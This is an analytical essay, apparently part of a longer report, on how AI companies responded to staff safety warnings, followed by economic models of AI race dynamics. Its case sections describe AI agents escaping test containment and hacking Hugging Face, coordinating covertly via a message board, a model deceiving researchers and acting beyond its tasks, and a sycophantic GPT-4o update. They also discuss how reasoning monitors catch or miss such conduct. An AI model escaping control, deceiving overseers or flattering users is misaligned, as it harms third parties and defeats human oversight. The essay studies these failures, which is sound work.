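The board can overrule the executive only if it hears about the case, so it should get Lena's page and any dissent before the launch. If the company adopts the approval rule, somebody has to build it, check that it works and watch real orders in the first months. Lena should get a reply that addresses her evidence. If she hears only that the company takes safety seriously, she can't tell whether anyone considered the danger, and she has less reason to report the next danger she sees.

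## What AI companies did with warnings from their own staff

Lena's warning is invented. Outsiders depend on leaks, news reports and the companies' own accounts to learn about real ones. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, where executives let work continue after some warnings and stopped it after others.

### The emails about monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier. According to Business Standard's version, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release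 the models on time. The two employees say the company then added no security measures.

OpenAI's reply, as reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, does not contradict the employees' account. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri also said that the company had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster.

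The evidence for the exchange is good, because the *Times* saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on two unnamed people. The emails are not public, so we don't know whether they described a particular danger or asked for a particular measure. But OpenAI has since confirmed the main factual point. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated monitors already read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of the company's internal coding work, but did not run on the tests that led to the break-in.

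It is also unclear which executives answered. Employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman is not deeply involved. That doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

The two employees said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company either ignored them or acted very slowly. Some outsiders had a similar experience. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose people's ChatGPT conversations on a hacked device. His report went unanswered until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at the company. It then reached the right engineers, who fixed the flaw. The official channel held up Wardle's report, but the emails to executives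 reached them and received an answer, so a blocked channel can't explain what happened to those emails.

### What other staff saw in May and June

The emails were a strategic warning, about a weakness in OpenAI's testing. Meanwhile, other employees were seeing signs of the break-in itself.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The staff who investigated traced it to agents in a test of hacking ability, which were again using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

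After agents overloaded and crashed an internal service, investigators found on 5 July that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July.

The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May. This resembles the CIA's handling of the al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia, where part of the agency had a useful fact that the people who needed it lacked. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone telling an executive in May or June that agents might attack another company. The team's observation in May was therefore a signal that nobody turned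 into a warning, which is a different failure from the executives' answer to the emails.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. A test in which agents try to break into software will produce plenty of activity that looks like an attack, much as Egypt's yearly exercise produced troop movements that looked like preparations for war. On-call staff might reasonably have seen the alert as a sign that the test was working. But the agents had been told to attack a target inside the test, and using an internal service to move around OpenAI's network went beyond that instruction.

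OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning, so we don't know what it was. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the report, objects to this omission. OpenAI's verdict on the signs differs slightly between two documents it published on 26 August. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". In the shorter public account, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting that somebody made a mistake.

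### Would better monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI thinks monitoring would have helped a good deal. When it later ran its monitors on records of the incident, they were very good at flagging what the agents had done. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That extra day would have mattered because much of the attack took place within 13 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

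This estimate is questionable because OpenAI had improved its monitors after the incident to better detect the kinds of behavior involved. A monitor improved in response to an attack will do well at detecting the same attack. The monitoring available in the spring might have been less sensitive, and we don't know whether the employees had asked for this kind of monitoring.

Staff also have to act on an alert. OpenAI's security tools gave three relevant alerts before the end of July. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, stopped and restarted testing after the alert of 5 July, and shut the tests down for good only after the third. Suppose the extra monitoring had a 90 percent chance of catching the agents in time. The chance of preventing the attack would then have been 60 percent if staff stopped the test after two in three such alerts, and 30 percent if they stopped it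 after one in three.

However, the new alerts would probably have been more persuasive than the old ones. An alert about network traffic has several innocent explanations. The monitors read what the agents write while working on a task, and one agent wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". A staff member who read that would have found it hard to conclude that the test could go on.

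Such monitoring works only if models write down what they are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and trained its models in a way meant to reduce it. In this incident the agents wrote openly about hacking, so the weakness would have mattered little.

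As well as lacking monitoring, the test ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its public products, because the company wanted to measure how well the models could hack without them. In later tests, adding the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT could reduce attempts to break into the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Including them in the original test might have prevented more harm than monitoring, but the test would then have been a poorer measure of what the models could do at their worst. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure to make its models behave as intended as a failure of security. Better monitoring would have made the behavior easier to interrupt but would not have corrected it.

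On balance, the employees' concern was justified. Better monitoring would probably have shortened the attack on Hugging Face and might have prevented it, but it would have been less likely to stop the agents from first reaching the internet in May.

### Why the executives may have said no

The executives' stated reason was speed, which fits the incentive explanation, but the rest of the case fits it less well. Incentives should make a company careful about dangers to itself, and this danger fell partly on OpenAI. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. OpenAI then had to delay some of its most important research. An executive who cared only about the company but correctly judged the danger might well have approved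 the monitoring.

OpenAI eventually accepted using about a fifth more computing, and the increase would presumably have been similar in the spring. The main change by August was in what executives believed about the danger, or in how much of the harm they expected the company to bear. The danger had also grown because the models had become more capable. Still, executives seem more likely to have discounted the danger in the spring than to have correctly calculated that others would bear the harm.

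That conclusion would be wrong if the emails were vague. An executive who read only that monitoring was inadequate could have agreed and still thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test result. Lena's page included a probability, a description of what might happen and a proposed step, but the published accounts contain none of these.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes validated their doubts, fed their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained what had happened before the release.

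Some of the OpenAI testers who tried the model by hand said its behavior felt slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who received the update early seemed to like it. The people in charge gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which OpenAI called the wrong decision.

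The warning reached the decision-makers in time and they considered it, so the fault was not in the channel. Nor was it obviously foolish to prefer measurements to a feeling. What they overlooked was how little the measurements could tell them. Suppose the testers' unease meant a 20 percent chance that the update had a serious flaw. If an update that flatters people does well with users 90 percent of the time, and a sound one does well 70 percent of the time, good results should have *raised* the chance of a flaw to about 24 percent:

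0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24 percent.

People like flattery, so testing whether users like a model can't rule out that it flatters them. But this is clear only to someone who already suspects flattery, and the warning "it feels off" didn't suggest it. If a tester had written "it agrees with me when I'm wrong," the executives would have had a reason to distrust the user tests and a specific behavior they could check in an afternoon.

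This evidence is fairly strong, because OpenAI was admitting a mistake and had little reason to invent the testers' doubts. But it is the company's own summary, and the testers might describe their warning as firmer than the summary suggests.

### The user OpenAI did not report

The testers' warning was vague, but in February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a case with a more specific one. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged an account whose user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the police named the same person as the attacker in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

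The *Journal* relied on people familiar with the discussion, and OpenAI confirmed the outline of the newspaper's account. OpenAI said the messages had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

The staff who gave this warning identified a person, which intelligence services often cannot do, but they did not say when or where an attack might happen. OpenAI's standard included the word "imminent", so the missing date was decisive. The case is consistent with Dahl's view that leaders need precise intelligence before they act, though it fits slightly awkwardly because the leaders themselves decided how precise a warning had to be.

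OpenAI had reason to set a strict standard for reporting users to the police. Many people write about violence because they are angry or are working on a novel. Suppose one in 200 users whose messages look this alarming would go on to attack someone. Reporting all of them would send the police to 199 harmless people for each attacker, and people might stop confiding in ChatGPT. But the police can look into a report without arresting anyone, and they can check it against information OpenAI doesn't have, such as earlier calls to the same address. Banning the account protected OpenAI's product but gave nobody outside the company any information. The choice was like the one in Rwanda, where peacekeepers could have taken a small step to learn more from the informant.

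Even so, the decision was not clearly a warning–response gap, because the leaders heard the warning and rejected it for a reason that addressed its substance. Whether that reason was good enough depends on how often such messages precede real attacks, which OpenAI is better placed than anyone to study. We also cannot say that a call in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

### What made OpenAI pause

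OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first was the Hugging Face incident. The second was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, which means roughly that a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu, an American congressman. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, which had already happened, the finding about Astra was a forecast,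 since Astra had not attacked anybody.

The dates suggest that the event, more than the forecast, led OpenAI to pause training. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the two-week pause took place in late July. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, at least a week after the pause began. Worrying test results may have been circulating before then, so the forecast could have played some part from the start. The forecast better explains what happened afterwards. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, and on 18 August much of the work on the model was still waiting for more secure systems. Sabin reports that the company was also delaying Astra's release. The delay can't have been long, because GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

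The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be working offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. It stopped training and testing its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and looked for others by attacking its own system. Kahn points out that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its new safeguards in August, and concludes that the safeguards were not sufficient.

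This second incident did far less damage than the first, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work. In late June its staff had seen agents moving around an internal network and let the test go on. Three months later, the company halted its most advanced training over an unauthorized conversation with a chatbot. It had probably learned something from Hugging Face, and it probably also could no longer risk being seen to carry on. A single pause, made under such close public attention, isn't enough to tell the two reasons apart.

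The pause ended on 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes moving this work to an offline environment and using the company's strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened test machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the same day that training had resumed. If the attacks took place before training restarted, the pause gave OpenAI time to find weaknesses that a model in training might otherwise have found first.

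### The launch OpenAI canceled

Neither pause shows executives stopping work because an employee predicted trouble. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. 杨's summary attributes the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised.

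OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and did things beyond the tasks it was given, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The decision-makers accepted the warning, which was specific, rested on tests that others at the company could repeat, and came before any customer had the model.

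OpenAI also gave up relatively little by accepting the warning when it did. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to offer. The announcement came eight days after the second escape, while training was still paused. Executives were under pressure to show restraint, and a dangerous launch would have been unusually embarrassing. In the cost-loss model, *C* was low and the company's share of any harm, *s*, was high. The case shows that a warning from OpenAI's staff can stop a launch, but the conditions in this case favored stopping.

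### Anthropic and Google

Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. 杨 summarizes a *Times* account that Google had disclosed a similar incident. The three companies therefore had some of the same evidence as OpenAI, from their own models.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. This could have been a reasoned response if Anthropic's test environments were more secure than OpenAI's or its incidents less serious. But Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

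The decision about Mythos Preview is the clearest example of any of these companies acting on a forecast. Anthropic had test results showing what attackers might do with the model, and restricted it before they could. Anthropic also gave what future models might do as its reason for the November pause, though it announced the pause within a week after the Axios report about worried employees. There is no public account of who warned the executives in either case, or whether anyone had to persuade them.

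Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable pause. It may have delayed training or a release without saying so, since companies usually don't have to explain the timing of their releases.

### Grading the cases

Ikani's scale grades a case separately on its analysis, its process and its politics, which helps show how little these cases have in common. For the two pauses, the grades are for OpenAI's response to the danger of another escape, since the first had already happened. Anthropic's decisions are left out because too little is known about the warnings behind them.

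| Case | Analytical | Process | Political | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about monitoring, 2026 | Near success | Full success | Significant failure | Emails seen by reporters; outcome from two unnamed employees |
| Signs of the break-in, May–July 2026 | Moderate | Significant failure | Not tested | OpenAI's technical report |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Significant failure | Full success | Moderate | OpenAI's own account |
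| User later named in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2025 | Near success | Full success | Moderate | News report from unnamed people; outline confirmed by OpenAI |
| Pause announced in August 2026 | Moderate | Near success | Near success | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Near success | Full success | Full success | OpenAI's confirmation and news reports |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Near success | Full success | Full success | OpenAI's reports and news coverage |

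Several grades could be one step higher or lower. The analytical grade for the emails would be lower if they turn out to have been vague. The August pause gets only a moderate analytical grade because OpenAI's new controls still had the gap that an agent found in September. The political grade for the GPT-4o update reflects that the decision-makers considered the testers' doubts and then withdrew the update quickly.

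Bureaucratic politics explains less here than it does for September 11 or "Jericho Wall". In four of the five cases where employees raised a concern or noticed signs of trouble, the message reached people who could act on it. Many of OpenAI's few thousand employees could email an executive directly, whereas a sergeant in Israeli intelligence could not easily email the chief of staff. In the fifth case, the signs of the break-in did not reach people who could act on them, and outsiders know about it only because OpenAI published its investigation. Failures in the middle of an organization may be common and just harder for reporters to find.

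### The warnings nobody hears about

The public record of warnings at AI companies overrepresents the ones that failed. An employee has a reason to talk to a reporter if an executive ignored their warning, especially once the harm has happened, but not if the warning led to another week of testing. The company seldom announces the extra testing either, because that would mean admitting that the model had a problem.

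The public record can badly overstate how often executives ignore warnings. Suppose staff at a company give 100 serious warnings in a year and executives act on 80. Of the 20 they ignore, five come before a visible accident, and reporters learn about four of these. The company announces two of the 80 cases in which it acted. The public then knows of six warnings, four of which were ignored, so executives appear to have ignored two-thirds of the warnings when they actually ignored one-fifth.

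The same public record could come from a much worse company. Suppose executives ignore 80 warnings and act on 20, but most of the ignored warnings concern slow harms that nobody traces back to a model. Reporters might again learn of four ignored warnings, and the company might again announce two it acted on, so we can't tell from the six known cases which company we are looking at.

Companies also choose which successes to publish. A large pause is hard to hide from employees, customers and investors, and it can make a company look responsible. Smaller delays usually stay private. When Axios asked Anthropic about worried staff, the company mentioned that it had delayed the early training of a recent model. Outsiders might never have heard of the delay if Axios had not asked.

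The dismissals at OpenAI may make this record even less complete. Two of the three safety staff it fired, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Forlini reports that the joint letter from all three dealt mainly with OpenAI's ability to monitor its advanced models and its use of outside auditors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who know about ignored warnings on monitoring now have more reason to keep quiet. A drop in such stories next year could therefore mean either that OpenAI's executives are heeding more warnings or that fewer employees are willing to disclose the ignored ones.

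For this reason, the cases are better evidence about how warnings fail than about how often they fail. The emails show that executives at a leading company put the schedule ahead of a justified warning, though the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that executives at the same company gave up a launch a few months later. Estimating a rate would require a list of warnings that staff recorded before anyone knew how they would turn out, including false alarms and warnings that led to no more than a second test.

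## How competition between AI companies changes the response

An executive may believe a warning but still not act on it, because delaying a model gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and publishing the warning may show them how far the company has got. In the cost-loss model, a single decision-maker weighs the harm against a fixed cost of acting. When a company has rivals, that cost depends on what they decide when facing the same choice.

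Governments also worry about falling behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In June, Jack Clark of Anthropic had compared AI development to a car with only a gas pedal, but the company did not call for an immediate unilateral pause, Quartz (2026) reported.

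Stronger evidence of danger may not slow the race between AI companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, such a disaster has little effect unless it also changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading to new liability rules. It can even speed up the race, for instance because a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may decide that it had better win.

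### Warnings as news about progress

A company that warns about a dangerous ability in its own model also reveals that it has built a model with that ability. When Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview, its competitors learned about its progress as well as the danger.

Companies do react to news of this kind. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, had been solved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they then set an unreleased model to work on the remaining ones. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the rumors and a jump in the model's performance had "inspired" the effort. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematics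 is not a dangerous capability, and OpenAI had already built the model, but a rumor helped redirect a large amount of computing within days.

### Ding's model of a warning and a rival

Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, works out what happens when companies expect such reactions. Company A has evidence that others can verify that its model has a dangerous ability. A also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that A has reached a milestone that its rival, company B, could still hope to match. A can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the danger and lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by repairing software, but it does not mention A's progress. B then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research.

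The warning confirms the danger, which makes rushing riskier for B. But it also suggests that A is ahead, because tests find dangerous abilities more often in advanced projects, and this makes catching up more valuable.

The example below uses invented values in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that A is advanced, given that it has evidence of danger | 0.6 |
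| *u* | How likely B must think it is that A is advanced before accelerating pays | 0.5 |
| *K_H* | What A loses if B accelerates and A is advanced | 3 |
| *K_L* | What A loses if B accelerates and A is less advanced | 1 |
| *b* | A's reward for reporting, including the benefit of a lower accident risk | 2, then 3 |
| *k* | A's cost of reporting, such as outside checks; any value from 0 to *C* is equally likely | varies |
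| *C* | The highest possible cost of reporting | 8 |
| *x* | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | to be found |

A publishes if the reward is greater than the cost of reporting plus the loss it expects from B's reaction. An advanced company therefore publishes when *k* is below *b* − *K_H* *x*, and a less advanced one when *k* is below *b* − *K_L* *x*. Since every cost from 0 to *C* is equally likely, their chances of publishing are

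(*b* − *K_H* *x*)/*C* and (*b* − *K_L* *x*)/*C*.

An advanced company has more to lose, so it stays silent more often whenever there is some chance that B will accelerate.

We can find that chance by starting with a reward of 2. If B never accelerated, both kinds of company would publish a quarter of the time. After a warning, there would still be a 60 percent chance that A was advanced, so B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, an advanced company would lose 3 by publishing and gain at most 2, so it would never publish. Every warning would then come from a less advanced company, and B would have no reason to accelerate.

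B's behavior can therefore settle only somewhere in between, where it accelerates just often enough that half of all warnings come from advanced companies. At that point B is indifferent between its two options. Ding's formula for the chance of acceleration is

*x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b*† is the reward at which B would accelerate after every warning. In the example, *b*† = 3 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2)/0.1 = 7, so B accelerates after 2/7, or about 29 percent, of warnings. Now suppose somebody raises the reward for reporting from 2 to 3.

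| | *b* = 2 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced company with evidence publishes | 14% | 21% |
| Chance that a less advanced company with evidence publishes | 21% | 32% |
| B's belief, after a warning, that A is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that B accelerates after a warning | 29% | 43% |
| Chance that evidence leads to a warning and then to acceleration | 5% | 11% |

The higher reward produces more warnings, but it also more than doubles the share of warnings that set off a race. This happens because the reward leads advanced companies that used to stay silent to issue warnings. If B kept accelerating after only 29 percent of warnings, its belief that A was advanced would rise to about 54 percent, and it would want to accelerate every time. More frequent acceleration deters enough advanced companies from warning to bring that belief back to 50 percent. An official who checked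 only whether the published warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of companies as before would miss the increase in races.

The belief stays at exactly 50 percent only because B has a single known threshold. If rivals differ in how hard it is for them to accelerate, Ding shows that a larger reward raises the belief a little and still increases both warnings and acceleration. Two other assumptions matter more. If *q* were no higher than *u*, B would never accelerate after a warning, and advanced companies would have no extra reason to keep quiet. And if A were too far ahead for B to catch up, news of A's progress would discourage B instead.

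### When voluntary warnings still make people safer

A warning may still be worth giving even if it speeds up a rival. In Ding's model, a voluntary warning always lowers the risk of an accident if the company publishes it only to avoid the accident. This is because such a company would pay for the checks and accept the chance of losing ground only if it expected the precautions to reduce the risk by more than the rival's acceleration would increase it.

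This reasoning fails once the company has something else to gain. Suppose the precautions lower the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and acceleration by B raises it by 6. With a reward of 2, B accelerates after 29 percent of warnings, which adds about 1.7 points of risk on average, so the average warning still helps slightly. With a reward of 3, acceleration adds about 2.6 points, and the average warning does net harm. Warnings stop helping on average at a reward of about 2.3, but total risk is lowest at a reward of about 1.2. A subsidy for warnings can therefore be too large. Ding finds that a subsidy helps only if the company's own losses from an accident would be fairly small, since otherwise it already has enough reason to warn.

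Publicity also counts as an outside reward. If Sam Altman was right that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was partly marketing, Anthropic's decision to publish it is weaker evidence that publishing made anyone safer. The guarantee holds even if the company cares only about itself, because in the model one accident would hit the whole industry, so whatever lowers the company's own risk lowers everyone's. The guarantee can fail if the harms are separate, for example if one company's warning protects its own customers while a rival's haste endangers other people.

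Adding a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem, alongside public warnings, reduces the risk of setting off a race, because advanced companies can report without alerting their rival, B. If B still often sped up after public warnings, all the advanced companies would switch to the confidential channel, and only companies with no lead would still warn publicly. In Ding's numerical example, adding the channel reduces the chance that B accelerates after a public warning from 61 to 8 percent.

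### Warnings that look manipulative

Ding assumes that nobody doubts the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, drops that assumption. It describes two companies, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper first finds that companies wait for too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their position in the race. Suppose each of two companies would start the safety project at a 10 percent risk if it had no competitor, but waits for 40 percent because it has one. If both then find convincing evidence of a 30 percent risk, neither starts the project, and more convincing evidence of the same 30 percent risk would not change that. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis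 means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed.

The second result is that competition makes warnings harder to trust. A company that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to make the danger look worse than it is, and the rival knows this. Suppose the rival initially thinks a serious danger is 20 percent likely. If the company shares all its test results, the rival might see alarming evidence in 90 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent where it is not. By Bayes' rule, seeing such evidence should raise the rival's estimate to 69 percent. If the company can run many tests and share only the worst results, the rival might see equally alarming evidence in 60 percent of cases where the danger is not real. If the rate where it is real stays at 90 percent, the evidence should raise the estimate to only 27 percent.

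According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence, because a company gains little by exaggerating to someone who will soon run the same test. But a rival this close can probably also catch up, and Ding's model suggests that a company with a lead worth chasing has the most reason to keep quiet. Companies may therefore be least willing to give the warnings that rivals would find easiest to believe.

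Being able to check a warning doesn't guarantee a response either. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had little reason to think OpenAI was inventing the problem, because Anthropic's own models had also hacked real systems. Yet at first it saw no need to slow down.

### Why three companies race through a danger they can see

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more gets it to the end of the takeoff sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three, and nobody in the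 model doubts or hides that danger.

A company that slows down bears the whole cost of its own delay, while the other two share the gain in safety. It therefore counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, an effect that Gan calls the hazard externality. Gan measures the result as a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. (The hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole takeoff.)

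Under a common rule that slows all three equally, nobody loses their place. The hurdle is then just *r*, the 0.25 percent a month by which the companies discount later profits. For a racing company it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

*N* is the number of companies, *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies could win or lose, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize. In the first term, the hazard externality triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

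| Case | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but arriving early wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Companies compete for the prize, and they don't count all of the hazard they add. These two problems reinforce each other, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing only the reward for speed cuts the risk to 12 percent. If companies still competed for the prize but each counted all of the hazard it adds, the risk would be 33 percent.

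A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the other two slow down somewhat instead of rushing to take advantage, and cut the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is a large improvement but only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Safety audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not remove the reason to race.

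### What the 18 and the 69 months depend on

Gan assumes the 18 months, taking that figure and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of competition so that companies in the model race at that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies are racing this fast. The 69 months are a result of the model, but they depend on the same inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, the common rule would stretch it to 84.

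Delay helps in the model mainly because safety researchers keep learning. Gan sets their rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Without this learning, a slower takeoff would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the danger continued afterwards, the benefit of delay could be larger or smaller.

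These results also depend on the initial risk. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for a racing company drops from about 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is still nearly seven times the hurdle under the common rule. At this lower initial risk, the hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which they can be removed.

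Under the common rule, research gets 0.06 percent of computing, which is close to a halt. Gan chose that share to maximize the three companies' joint profits. It is not an estimate of the best pace for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The more robust conclusion is that companies can agree about a danger, want to avoid it, and still go much faster than they would if they chose a pace together.

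### When rivals might slow down anyway

Whether competing companies race can depend on how great the danger is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, it no longer makes sense for a company to race at full speed whatever happens, even if its rival does, and the two can settle at a safe pace. At levels in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

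This gives warnings a role they lack in Gan's model. A warning that raises both companies' estimate of the danger from low to intermediate makes restraint possible, but each company must still believe that the other will also hold back. The same two economists study that belief in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a company that stops cannot start again. If the companies have little trust in each other's rationality, both race until disaster strikes.

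In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival notices. News of progress starts a race in Ding's model because the rival there was keeping to a normal pace until a single warning gave it a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies are already holding back, and regular news lets each see that the other is doing the same. But more openness isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* finds that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Very fast detection removes that problem.

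### From an employee's warning to the company's position

All these models treat a company as one person who already knows about the danger. In reality, an employee finds it, and executives decide whether to believe it. The models leave out most of the ways a warning can fail, such as when a manager never passes it on or an executive has already made up his mind.

This omission makes public silence hard to interpret. Suppose that in Ding's example only half of the warnings from staff reach and convince the executives, whether or not the company is advanced. With a reward of 2, the chances of publishing would fall from 14 and 21 percent to about 7 and 11 percent. The mix of companies that publish would stay the same, and so would the rival's response. An outsider who saw only the public warnings could not tell whether executives were keeping quiet for competitive reasons or had never accepted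 the warning.

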